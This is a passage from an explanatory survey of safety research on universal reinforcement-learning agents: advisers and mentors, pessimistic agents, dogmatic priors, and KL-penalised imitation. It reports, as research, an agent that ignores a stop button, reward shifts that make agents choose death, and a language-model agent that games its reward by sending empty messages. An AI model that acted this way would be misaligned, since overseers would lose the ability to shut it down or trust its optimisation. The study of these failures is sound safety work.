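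Any policy that achieves the minimum must toss a fair coin for as long as every reward has been 1, because otherwise a secret sequence could contain the less likely action. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the agent can then do anything after its first 0, sensible or not, and still achieve the minimum. The minimum is higher for a more patient agent, rising to 0.99 for γ = 0.99.

### Delegating to an adviser

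Kosoy concludes that no algorithm can deal with traps without prior knowledge of the environment. For any task a person can do, someone already has that knowledge, but it is often partly intuitive and hard to specify formally. Kosoy therefore lets a person sometimes act in the agent's place.

In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent has an extra action, delegating, which lets an adviser choose an ordinary action for it. The agent sees both the choice and its result. Kosoy only requires that the adviser never enters a trap or otherwise destroys long-term value, and that in every situation it takes a best long-term action with a probability above some small ε. In a bandit, where no action is a trap, even an adviser who chooses at random can meet these requirements.

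The agent begins with a finite list of equally likely hypotheses. Each combines a finite Markov decision process with a policy that an acceptable adviser might follow in it. The agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis at fixed intervals. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not yet discarded implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the adviser. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise a remote possibility of danger could make it delegate forever.

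In the heaven-or-hell pair, an acceptable adviser never goes left in E₁ and never goes right in E₂. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates to the adviser, who takes it to heaven.

The same mechanism works against a dogmatic belief, because it gives the agent evidence about an action it has never taken. Suppose that under the ordinary hypothesis, going left gives a reward of 0.3 at every step and going right gives 1. Under another hypothesis, the punishing twin, the first move right leads to hell. When the agent draws the ordinary hypothesis, its best action is to go right. An acceptable adviser would never go right in the twin, so the agent delegates. If the twin is false, the adviser goes right with a probability above ε, and that action refutes the twin before any reward arrives. If the twin is true, the adviser keeps going left, which gradually counts against the ordinary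 hypothesis.

Because each delegation is informative on average, the agent needs only a limited number. Kosoy proves that the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 16 times as far ahead, the bound on regret halves and the bound on delegations doubles. Both the regret and the share of steps that the agent delegates go to 0 as γ approaches 1.

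These bounds are weak when the agent has many hypotheses, because the regret bound for N hypotheses contains the factor N^(3/2). For a thousand hypotheses, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant, the bound falls below 1 only when 1 − γ is under 10^(−18). The algorithm must also be given γ in advance to set its threshold and the length of its intervals, and the theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, situations and actions.

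### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter drop these restrictions. Their agent can consider any countable class of environments, including the class of all computable environments, but they give up a bound on regret. They call the adviser a mentor, as in the agent Mentee.

The agent has a level of pessimism β, such as 0.95. At each step, it ranks the environments by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than β of the total. It then finds the policy whose worst value among these environments is highest. An environment that is hell from the start no longer makes every policy worthless if its weight is too small for it to be kept. Prior weights therefore matter again, because they help determine which environments the agent considers.

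Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs a rule for when to defer to the mentor. At each step, it draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

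Suppose again that going left gives a reward of 0.3 and going right a reward of 1, and that a dogmatic prior gives the punishing twin a weight of 0.9 and the ordinary environment 0.1. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps both. In the worst case, going right is worth 0 and going left 0.3, so the agent goes left when it acts by itself. Suppose it already knows that the mentor would always go right. It draws the ordinary environment with probability 0.1, and the mentor's advantage of 0.7 then exceeds the random margin with probability 0.35. The agent therefore defers with probability 3.5% at each step, and first does so after about 29 steps on average. The mentor goes right and gets a reward of 1, which refutes the twin. If the twin had been the true environment, the mentor would have led the agent into hell.

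Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent has the same two guarantees as Mentee, one for its performance and one for how often it defers to the mentor. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are in the classes the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. An earlier agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) has similar guarantees, but it hands whole episodes to a human mentor.

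The pessimistic agent also has a safety guarantee for events that have never happened. Let E be any such event, for example a kind of accident nobody has thought of. The proof uses an environment μ_E that behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens, and then gives reward 0 forever. As long as the agent keeps μ_E in its set of environments, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers.

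As with the twins in a dogmatic prior, the ratio of the two weights stays fixed until E happens. The weight of the true environment may fall through bad luck, but it drops to a hundredth of its starting value with a probability of at most 1%. Cohen and Hutter deduce that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/w(μ_E).

If the twin has a prior weight of 0.001 and β is 0.99999, this is 1%. A Bayes-optimal agent averages over environments, so a dogmatic prior needs to put a large weight on its twins. A pessimistic agent uses the minimum instead, so a twin with a thousandth of the weight has the same effect.

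The designers don't have to describe E, but the class of environments must contain the true environment's twin for E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this with classes defined by limits on computing time and memory, for events that a program can recognise within suitable limits. Choosing β is harder, because the bound depends on the weight of a twin that the designers may be unable to name. A period in which the mentor takes every action can raise the weight of the true environment, but it doesn't change the ratio of the twin's weight to the true environment's, which may be very small for a complicated event.

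The guarantee covers harmless new events as well as accidents, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to try a better medicine either. Once the mentor has caused an event and reward has continued, that observation refutes the model in which the event ends reward, and the agent may cause the event too.

A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of 1/2. At every level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform human mentors in complex environments, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. That argument is informal, and the theorem guarantees only mentor-level performance.

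### When a mentor is not enough

A mentor doesn't help in every setting. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of these payoffs, so a 99.9% chance in each of 1,000 rounds gives a 37% chance overall. They prove that in general, any algorithm either constantly asks the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

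They also show that if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard setting, where there are no catastrophes, the regret relative to the mentor and the rate of questions can both go to 0 as the number of rounds grows. This replaces an assumption about the environment with one about how hard the mentor's policy is to learn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also includes a version in which regret adds up the irreversible damage instead of multiplying chances of survival. Sublinear regret would be too weak a goal here, because a total of √T over T rounds is sublinear but would allow 1,000 units of damage over a million rounds. The goal is therefore *subconstant* regret, meaning that the total over all T rounds goes to 0 as T grows. If the mentor is optimal, the total never falls during a run of fixed length T, but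 an agent designed for a longer run must finish it with less total damage.

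## Choosing a prior to shape an agent's behaviour

A designer could use a dogmatic prior to make an agent behave in a chosen way, although Leike and Hutter presented such priors as a malfunction. The designer can make an agent with a finite lifetime follow any deterministic policy, and one with an unlimited lifetime follow any computable deterministic policy that keeps earning enough reward.

An observer who knows only that an agent is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior therefore knows very little about it. To predict what the agent will do, the observer must also know its prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence".

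### What an installed behaviour is worth

To build a dogmatic prior for a policy π, the designer needs a program that gives π's action after every possible history, and could simply run that program instead. Using the prior differs only in that the agent may deviate from π when it expects a value of ε or less from following it. After deviating, the agent acts as it would have under the original prior.

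This exit is a safety problem because it can let the agent ignore a stop button. Suppose π includes the rule "stop working when the operator presses the button", and a stopped agent gets reward 0. Once the operator presses the button, obeying has a value of 0. If ignoring the button has a value of 0.8 under the original mixture and ε is 0.01, it has a value of 0.008 under the dogmatic prior, so the agent ignores the button. A smaller ε doesn't help, because the value of ignoring the button would still be above 0. The designer would have to reward the agent for stopping, for example with 0.02 per step.

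The installed behaviour also rests on a false belief that the agent never chooses to test, but an accident can test it. Suppose a software fault replaces the agent's action with a random one about once in a million steps, which gives a 63% chance of at least one fault within a million steps. If the faulty action departs from π and a nonzero reward follows, the agent learns that it is not in a punishing twin and permanently loses the belief that kept it following π.

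A prohibition takes less work to specify than a whole policy. The designer can use twins that copy an environment until the agent takes a forbidden action, and then give reward 0 forever. The proof for dogmatic priors also applies here. As long as some permitted policy is worth more than ε, the agent obeys the prohibition and picks the permitted policy with the highest value in the original mixture. But the designer needs a program that recognises every forbidden action. Such a program is easy to write for "never press the red button", but nobody knows how to write one for "never deceive anyone".

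### Trading beliefs for goals

A designer can get the same behaviour by changing the agent's rewards instead of its prior. The agent ranks policies by the sum of w(ν) · V(π, ν) over all environments, so only the product of weight and value affects its choices. Doubling an environment's weight and halving every reward in it leaves that product unchanged.

The table compares two agents in the earlier example, where staying left gives a reward of 0.3 and going right gives 1 in the ordinary environment but 0 in the twin. The first agent has the dogmatic prior. The second considers the two environments equally likely, but cares nine times as much about reward in the twin.

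| | Weight of twin / ordinary | Importance of twin / ordinary | Staying left | Going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 / 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second agent | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

New observations multiply both agents' weights by the same factors, so the two agents go on making the same choices.

One can also write the dogmatic prior as a goal that doesn't mention twins at all. A twin pays the same as the original until the agent departs from π, and nothing from then on. Rewards before a departure therefore count in full, and rewards from the departure on count only in the originals, which have a share ε of the weight. For any policy σ,

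V(σ, ξ′) = expected reward before the departure + ε · expected reward from the departure on

where both expectations use the original mixture ξ and the usual discounting. So an AIXI with a dogmatic prior behaves exactly like an agent with ordinary beliefs that values everything it gets after leaving π at a fraction ε of the normal rate. Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI to goals of this kind, which assign a utility to whole histories instead of adding up rewards. They prove that an optimal policy exists as long as the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that what happens in the distant future makes little difference. Discounting ensures this here.

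The dogmatic agent expects hell with probability 0.9 if it goes right, while the agent with the altered goal has no false belief and places less value on what lies to the right. The altered goal is therefore the better design if people want to use the agent's forecasts. It doesn't make the behaviour more robust, since both agents ignore the shutdown button and abandon π after the same accident.

Someone who sees only the agent's actions cannot separate its beliefs from its goals. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a related problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A machine that tries to infer what a person wants cannot determine the person's reward function from their policy if it doesn't know how rational they are.

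### A better prior or a period of forced learning

In a 2015 online debate, readers of Leike and Hutter's paper disagreed about the remedy. One side concluded that universality is too weak a requirement for a prior and that designers need a more specific one. An agent with a good prior would explore when exploring is worth the risk and hold back when it isn't.

This side also argued that no fixed rate of exploration could replace a good prior. Suppose two physical theories fit everything observed so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, which the existing data can't determine.

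The other side doubted that a single correct prior exists. They proposed the learning phase described earlier, in which an operator chooses the agent's actions. They argued that with enough data, agents with different universal priors would come to nearly the same beliefs, but conceded that this would take extremely long with an absurd prior. They added that even an agent with a perfect prior would need the learning phase. No real computer can work out all the consequences of a prior at once, so the agent would start with a distorted version of it.

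The main objection was that some bad hypotheses make the same predictions as the true one throughout the learning phase. One commenter imagined a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator would run that test, so training doesn't change the hypothesis's weight relative to the true one.

The damage depends on how large that weight is. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.6 from leaving the sun alone. Blowing up the sun is worth 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise, so the agent blows it up only if the hypothesis has a weight above 0.6. If describing the exception takes 20 extra bits on an ordinary machine, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the truth and does no harm. If an odd machine gives the hypothesis a weight of 0.7 and the truth 0.3, the hypothesis stays at 0.7 however long the learning phase lasts.

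Forced learning can correct errors that a safe experiment would reveal, but the prior has to be right about everything else. The advocates of a better prior have the stronger argument where actions are irreversible, but they could not define the prior they wanted, and the search for a natural universal machine has not produced one. They allowed that a learning phase might help with "semi-good" priors, which would reliably become good after a certain amount of forced exploration, but as far as they knew, no one had proposed such a prior. An adviser who already knows which actions are dangerous would avoid some of these difficulties.

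### Missing probability as death

The weights are not the only part of a prior that affects behaviour. Its semimeasures matter too, because their missing probability brings no reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how this affects an agent. They define the probability of death after history h and action a as

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

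where the sum runs over every observation and reward e that the environment ν could return. They prove that each policy has the same value in ν as in a second environment, where the agent enters a permanent state with reward 0 whenever it would have died in ν. The agent therefore treats the missing probability as a chance of hell, although nobody put a hell there on purpose.

Normally, adding the same constant to all rewards changes no decision, because it changes every policy's value equally. But the value of death stays at 0. Suppose an agent knows that one action gives a reward of 0.2 at every step and that another kills it. The agent stays alive, because living is worth 0.2 and dying is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.8 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

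Martin and colleagues prove that if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death as soon as one is available. Smaller shifts in the rewards give intermediate results. For example, if the designer subtracts 0.3 from every reward, the agent prefers death to a life worth 0.2 on the original scale, but not to one worth 0.4. So a designer who picks a reward range for convenience also sets how strongly the agent tries to survive.

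They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to define in advance which capabilities are too dangerous. But they acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

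**Survival makes a learning agent overconfident that it is safe.** The agent can never observe its own death, so its record contains only steps it survived. Suppose that one environment kills the agent with probability 1% at each step, another is identical but safe, and the agent initially gives the risky one a weight of 0.9. Each survived step multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.99, so after 459 steps its weight is about 8%. An agent in the risky environment has only a 1% chance of surviving that long, but if it does, it will wrongly believe that it is probably safe. Martin and colleagues prove that for AIXI with the standard prior, the estimated risk of death on the path it takes goes to 0 as it keeps surviving, whatever the true risk.

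This applies only to risks that the agent takes. If jumping off a cliff is certain death and everything else is safe, AIXI never jumps and gets no evidence about jumping, so its belief that jumping is fatal doesn't change. A dogmatic prior preserves a false belief about danger in the same way.

**The missing probability can also be read as ignorance.** Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a real chance of death. If it represents ignorance, one can value a policy by its worst result over all the ways of distributing the missing probability among possible futures. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst future gives 0 forever, so the policy has the same value as if the missing probability meant death.

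The result differs if 0 is not a possible reward. In the example with a safe and a perilous action, the only rewards are 1 and 2. Halving them as before to fit the 0-to-1 scale gives 1/2 and 1, so the reward in the worst future is always 1/2. Another option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1. The perilous action then always gives reward 1.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always safe | Always perilous | Better policy |
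|---|---|---|---|
| Death with reward 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Safe |
| Worst possible future | 0.50 | 0.67 | Perilous |
| Normalisation | 0.50 | 1.00 | Perilous |

The worst-case rule also removes the suicidal behaviour, because subtracting a constant from all rewards now lowers the value of the worst future as well. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest seeking a normalisation with a better philosophical basis. The environment is the same in all three rows of the table, so a designer who has fixed every weight in the prior must still choose how the agent should treat missing probability.

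### When an imitator fails as an anchor

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise them for moving too far from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The penalty is meant to let the model collect more reward without straying far from how people behave. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint can fail if the base model is a Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator has a prior over models of the people it observes, and predicts their next action from the posterior mixture.

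The penalty is usually the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the agent's policy π from the base policy β,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a))

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of actions a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base policy does about once in e^10, or 22,000, runs. If the base policy gives a sequence probability 0, no finite budget lets the agent produce it.

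So if the base policy were an exact copy of trusted people, the agent could never do anything they would never do. An imitator with limited data can't rule out every such action. Suppose that the people never take some action, while the imitator and the agent each take it with probability 1%. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so it is a good imitator by the usual standard. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, even though its divergence from the imitator is 0.

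**The theorem.** Let U be the agent's goal, E an event that has never happened before, and h the history at which it first happens. For any value v below the best achievable one, some policy has a value above v from then on, and its total divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, is at most about

K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program, ξ(h) is the probability that the mixture gives to the history, and d is a small constant. The third term is there because the program that searches for the policy needs this product as an input.

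The proof uses twins again. For every model of the people, the imitator's class contains a twin that acts identically until E happens and then follows the high-value policy. The twin's program is longer by at most the number of bits in the bound. If the bound is 20 bits, the twin has at least about a millionth of the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so data before then doesn't change their relative weights. After E, the agent can follow the twin for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

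A dogmatic prior works only when it gives the twins most of the weight. Here a weight of one millionth is enough, because the agent searches for behaviour that is both possible under the imitator and highly rewarded. An imitator acting alone would follow such a twin in only about one in a million cases. The theorem is therefore compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

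More training data barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and additional data can only lengthen the program needed to describe the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

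Switching to *total variation distance*, which adds up the differences in probability, would not solve the problem either. Even if the base policy copies the trusted people perfectly, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely.

The theorem shows that policies with nearly the highest reward fit within a small budget, but it does not show that they are harmful. Cohen and colleagues base that claim on earlier arguments that maximising an imperfect reward tends to lead to bad outcomes, for example because an agent could gain control of its own reward.

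Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. Conversations lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

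With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to write nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which silence became the expected pattern and continuing it used little more. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence but didn't have enough budget to stay silent throughout.

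GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within its budget relative to the model but exceeded it relative to the people the model imitates.

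In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple, unusual behaviour for a small one-time penalty. It doesn't test whether policies with nearly the highest reward are simple in general, because silence is simple regardless of how much reward it gets. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little.

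**A pessimistic anchor.** The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of the leading models of the people it imitates. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0. The missing 0.3 is the probability that it asks a person for help, and does not represent death or ignorance about the future.

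If the true model of the people is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, so a budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured against the people. With suitable settings, the true model stays among the leading ones with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Cohen and colleagues could not test this imitator because they had no practical way to approximate it. They accept that staying this close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman agent achieves.
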